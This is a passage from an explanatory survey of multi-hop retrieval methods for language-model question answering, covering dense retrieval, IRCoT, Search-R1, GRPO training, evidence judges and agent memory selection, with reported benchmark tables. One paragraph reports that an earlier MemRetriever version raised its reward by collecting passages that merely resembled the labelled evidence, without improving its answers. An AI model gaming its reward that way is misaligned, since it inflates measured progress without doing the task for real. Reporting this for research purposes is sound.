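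HotpotQA doesn't record which passage a reader needs first, so Xiong and colleagues assumed that the passage containing the answer comes last. The table shows how often the retrieved passages included both labelled passages.

| Method | Top 2 passages | Top 20 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word matching | 10.3% | 36.8% |
| Word matching and linked pages | 17.3% | 62.7% |
| Dense retrieval, one hop | 25.2% | 52.1% |
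| Dense retrieval, two hops, order ignored in training | 17.6% | 62.3% |
| Dense retrieval, two hops | 65.9% | 80.2% |

Retrieving in two hops helped little unless training respected the order of the passages. This is probably because a bridge question describes only one of its two passages. Training that ignores the order also pushes the first query toward the other passage, which has almost nothing in common with the question.

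### Keeping more than one chain

The 2014 network took the best fact at each hop and never reconsidered. Xiong and colleagues used *beam search*, which keeps several candidates at the first hop, extends each of them and ranks the resulting chains by the sum of their inner products. (The logarithm of a chain's probability would also subtract a term for each softmax total. The ranking leaves these terms out, although the one for the second hop differs between chains.)

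In the milk story, "Joe picked up the milk" is a tempting but wrong first choice. Suppose a system keeps two candidates and gives them these invented scores:

| First fact | Score | Best second fact | Score | Total | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe picked up the milk | 5.0 | Joe went to the kitchen | 3.1 | 8.1 | kitchen |
| Joe left the milk | 4.8 | Joe travelled to the office | 3.9 | 8.7 | office |

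A greedy system would discard "Joe left the milk" after the first hop and answer "kitchen". Beam search keeps it, and the strong second match moves its chain into first place. If the right fact had ranked third at the first hop, a beam of two would have discarded it too.

Xiong and colleagues reranked the search's 100 best chains with another language model, which read each chain together with the question. The share of questions whose top chain contained both labelled passages rose from 65.9% to 81.2%, so the search had often found the right chain but ranked it too low. The best competing system reached 75.7% and had to run a language model on more than 500 passages per question.

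Xiong and colleagues checked 50 of the remaining failures on bridge questions. Half were not really errors, because the system had found a different pair of passages that also answered the question. The other failures came from exact phrases that the vectors didn't capture, as in the 2014 network before it had word matching.

### Queries written by a language model

Dense retrieval needed tens of thousands of questions with labelled passages. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, replaced most of that training with written reasoning. Their method, IRCoT, needs only about 15 worked examples in the prompt. It runs as follows:

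1. Search with the question and collect a few paragraphs.
2. Have a language model read the question, the paragraphs and its reasoning so far, and write one more sentence of reasoning.
3. Search with that sentence and add the results to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is" or the model has written eight sentences.

A separate prompt then produces the answer from the collected paragraphs (at most 15). This worked better than taking the answer directly from the reasoning written during the search.

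One example in the IRCoT paper is the question of which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The coaster's Wikipedia article doesn't name the country, but it lets the model write that a company called Mack Rides made it. The next search then contains the company's name, which is the bridge entity. This step is needed because IRCoT uses an ordinary word-matching search engine, which could never get from "Lost Gravity" to an article about Mack Rides by itself.

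Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search on 500 questions from each of four collections. In the fourth, IIRC, each question starts from a given passage. The table shows IRCoT's gains in points. Recall is the share of labelled paragraphs that the system found, and both methods could retrieve at most 15 paragraphs.

| Collection | Recall, Flan-T5-XXL | Recall, GPT-3 | Answer F1, Flan-T5-XXL | Answer F1, GPT-3 |
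| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 7.9 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.3 | 22.6 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| MuSiQue | 3.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| IIRC | 10.2 | 21.2 | 2.5 | none |

Better retrieval doesn't always produce better answers. On IIRC, GPT-3 found many more of the labelled paragraphs but answered no better, probably because its training had already covered much of their content. It had scored about as well there with no search. The paragraphs mattered more on the other collections. A model with 3 billion parameters that used IRCoT outperformed GPT-3, which is 58 times larger but used only a single search.

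### Rewarding searches that lead to the right answer

IRCoT searches after every sentence, whether or not the model needs more information. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model can search several times or not at all. To search, it writes a query between two special markers, and a program inserts the results into the text before the model continues reasoning.

A search is a hard selection, so the error in an answer can't train it directly. *Search-R1* uses reinforcement learning instead, with a reward that *MemRetriever* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) describes as depending mainly on the final answer. Training skips the inserted search results because the model didn't write them. *Search-R1* reports average relative gains of 41% and 20% with two language models, compared with other retrieval methods that used the same search engine and training data.

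*ReSearch* (2025) also trains a model to search without any labelled reasoning steps. It uses an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt each question several times and compares the rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R)

If one of four attempts gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage A of 1.73, which makes all of its text more likely, and the others get −0.58. Every word in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless search in the successful attempt as much as the search that found the answer. If all four attempts fail, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

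This is weak supervision again, and Jiang and colleagues responded by bringing back labels for the supporting facts. Their model, MemRetriever, collects evidence for a second model that writes the answer. It earns a reward in three situations:

- **After a search**, the reward is the increase in the share of labelled evidence found, minus a small cost per query.
- **After removing passages**, it loses 0.6 for each labelled fact that the evidence no longer covers. If it loses none, it gains 0.1 for each passage removed, up to 0.3.
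- **After stopping**, the reward is the quality of the second model's answer.

An earlier version of MemRetriever was rewarded for retrieving passages that resembled the labelled evidence. It accumulated passages that looked relevant but lacked the key facts, and its rewards rose while the answers didn't improve.

In one of their examples, the question is which state the owner of the Russell Subdivision, a railroad line, has its headquarters in. MemRetriever first searches for the owner and finds CSX Transportation, then searches for the company's headquarters and finds Jacksonville, Florida. It keeps two of the six passages. The first also mentions that the line is in Kentucky, so a model that stopped there could easily have given the wrong state.

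On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, a single search for five notes led to 80.5% correct answers. MemRetriever, which can search several times, scored lower than that (78.5%) after learning to imitate example searches, but higher (83.0%) after reinforcement learning.

In *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Man and Nguyen (2026) list exact-match scores for several search methods. Their own system, Co-E, stores evidence as both text and triples, and uses each to update the other after every step.

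| System | Language model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRCoT | Qwen3-8B | 50.9 | 47.6 | 16.4 |
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| Co-E, one chain | Qwen3-8B | 59.6 | 70.1 | 49.3 |
| Co-E, several chains | Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 72.6 | 52.5 |

IRCoT, which needs no training, did better than Search-R1 on two of the three collections, but it also used a newer language model. Co-E could search Wikidata, a public database of facts, as well as text. This may have helped most on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions come partly from structured data. The table therefore ranks whole systems and can't show which search method is best. The models in the table are also small. Frontier models can run the same loop without special training, as GPT 5.6 Sol did on BABILong.

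### Errors that pass from one hop to the next

A wrong result at one hop becomes part of the next query. If a model using IRCoT wrote the wrong manufacturer for Lost Gravity, the next search would return accurate paragraphs about the wrong company, and the final answer would seem well supported. Jiang and colleagues saw two versions of this problem when they collected example searches. The queries drifted from a sensible first plan over several rounds, and the model tended to repeat nearly the same query after a failed search. The researchers added a plan to the prompt and limited the number of rounds.

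Exploring several chains also helps somewhat. Co-E scored 2.2 to 3.2 points higher with several chains than with one, but part of that gain may come from an extra step that checks candidate answers, which the single-chain version doesn't have.

A system can also check the answer at the end. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split each answer into separate claims and removed those that scored below a threshold. They set the threshold using answers whose claims a language model had checked, so that about 95% of the filtered answers should contain no unsupported claim. The filter raised the share of fully supported answers from 55.6%–76.0%, depending on the model and the questions, to 95.8%–97.2%.

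Most of this improvement came from answers containing fewer claims. The filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left about half to nine tenths of the answers empty, and an empty answer counted as fully supported. Rehman and Yeh's scoring method may also put later hops at a disadvantage, because it multiplies a claim's similarity to a retrieved document by that document's similarity to the original question. "Joe travelled to the office" has little in common with "Where is the milk now?", so a claim based on it would score low even if it were correct. Each test also used only 60 questions.

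### Deciding when the evidence is complete

Multi-hop dense retrieval always makes two hops, and IRCoT stops as soon as the model outputs an answer. Neither checks whether the evidence is complete. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a separate small language model, called the judge, for this check. It reads only the question and the evidence collected so far, and decides whether the evidence is enough. If not, it identifies what is missing.

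For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", the first search may identify Chris Columbus without giving his country of birth. The judge can then record "Chris Columbus" as the target and "country of birth" as the missing detail. The system adds both to the question and searches again. Another model selects sentences from the results, giving priority to those that give the missing detail. It can only return sentence numbers, so it can't alter the evidence. The system makes at most four searches.

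Li and colleagues used a stronger model to supply the correct decisions and trained the judge on evidence from actual runs, including repetitive and misleading passages. The judge therefore learns to deal with earlier mistakes, unlike the 2014 network.

On HotpotQA, the system had an answer F1 of 56.5, compared with 41.5 for IRCoT using the same language model to write answers. Its score fell to 52.5 without sentence selection, 50.8 with an untrained judge and 37.6 without any judge. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking what information is missing, even with an untrained judge. But removing the judge removes both the stopping decision and the improved queries, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

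The judge stopped the search too early in 6.44% of cases and continued it unnecessarily in 31.60%. Continuing unnecessarily is the better error, because it only takes extra time, while stopping early usually leads to a wrong answer. The true error rates are uncertain because Li and colleagues counted the evidence as complete once the system had retrieved every labelled article, but the judge sees only selected sentences. If the crucial sentence was not selected, continuing the search was correct but still counted as a mistake.

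### Selecting from an agent's own notes

AI agents that work with someone for months accumulate more records than fit in a prompt. One solution is to summarize the records, but summaries lose individual facts. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs to about 1/37 of their length, then tested it on 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and said it no longer had the information for the rest. The recurrent networks of 2014 had the same problem when they compressed a story into one vector.

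Zahn and Chana instead stored each fact as its own *Knowledge Object*, with a subject, a relation, a value and a source. A language model extracts the subject and relation from a question, and the system looks up the exact match. They tested this on 19 two-hop questions about 500 facts, such as one asking for a measurement of the drug that inhibits two given proteins. The system answered 15 correctly (78.9%), while a language model with all 500 facts in its prompt answered 6 correctly (31.6%).

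The lookup's lead over the full prompt is unlikely to be due to chance, although with so few questions the true accuracy could plausibly lie between 57% and 91% for the lookup and between 15% and 54% for the full prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found single facts almost perfectly among up to 7,000, so that step wasn't the obstacle. The lookup system also splits each question into steps, and its advantage may come from that as much as from the shorter prompt. All four of its errors occurred when it split a question incorrectly. Exact lookup is also sensitive to wording, and failed for 20% of questions with unusual phrasing.

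Most agent memories search by similarity instead, which can fill the prompt with repetitions. Feng and Fan (2026), in *Recall What Is Missing*, give the example of a question about which of Deborah's family and friends have died. An ordinary search returned several notes about her father and none about her friend Karlie. Their method, MemPursuit, selects each note for what it adds to those already chosen. It finds the weighted average of the chosen notes' vectors that comes closest to the question's vector f(q), and subtracts it:

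r = f(q) − Σ αₘ f(m)

The weights αₘ are never negative and add up to 1. The method next picks the note whose vector has the highest inner product with the remainder r, then recalculates all the weights.

In this invented example, the question's vector is (0.71, 0.71), with one number for her father and one for her friend.

| Note | Vector | Match with the question | Match with the remainder after the first choice |
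| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her father died | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.88 | already chosen |
| She misses her late father | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.83 | −0.16 |
| Her friend Karlie died | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.77 | 0.40 |

An ordinary search for two notes would return both notes about her father. MemPursuit chooses the first of them, which leaves a remainder of (−0.25, 0.43), and then chooses the note about Karlie.

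Feng and Fan tested this on LoCoMo by selecting ten notes from the same 200 candidates. Accuracy on multi-hop questions rose from 63.1% to 75.9%, and on single-hop questions from 79.7% to 87.9%. The selected notes covered every labelled conversation session for 84.5% of the questions, up from 77.1%. The advantage shrank as the number of notes increased and disappeared when the prompt included all 200.

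MemPursuit subtracts what it has found from the query, whereas the end-to-end memory network adds what it retrieves. The network can therefore search for Joe after finding "Joe left the milk", while MemPursuit would be less likely to choose other statements about Joe. This makes MemPursuit better suited to questions that need several separate facts, as in the Deborah example, than to questions that depend on a bridge entity. Feng and Fan acknowledge that it can't reason explicitly about how a note relates to the question.

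### Notes that seem irrelevant to the question

Even when the right note is in the prompt, a model may answer from its training instead, or apply the note to the wrong person. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent both errors by adding vectors to the model's internal state. For each note, a gate checks whether the question is about the note's subject. If it is, the system adds a vector that makes the model more likely to use the note, and if not, it adds one that makes the model less likely to use it.

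This worked well on questions about single facts. Qwen3-8B answered 7.5% of questions about other subjects with the note's content, down from 39.2%. But on 600 multi-hop questions about updated facts, accuracy fell from 69.0% with the notes alone to 62.2% with both vectors. The question doesn't mention the bridge entity, so the gate treats a note about that entity as irrelevant, and the system suppresses a fact the answer requires.

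Zhao and colleagues therefore used only the encouraging vector for multi-hop questions, which brought accuracy back to 69.3%. This reversed the loss but added almost no improvement, and the system must know in advance which questions are multi-hop. The 2014 network didn't have this problem because its second search also used the first fact.
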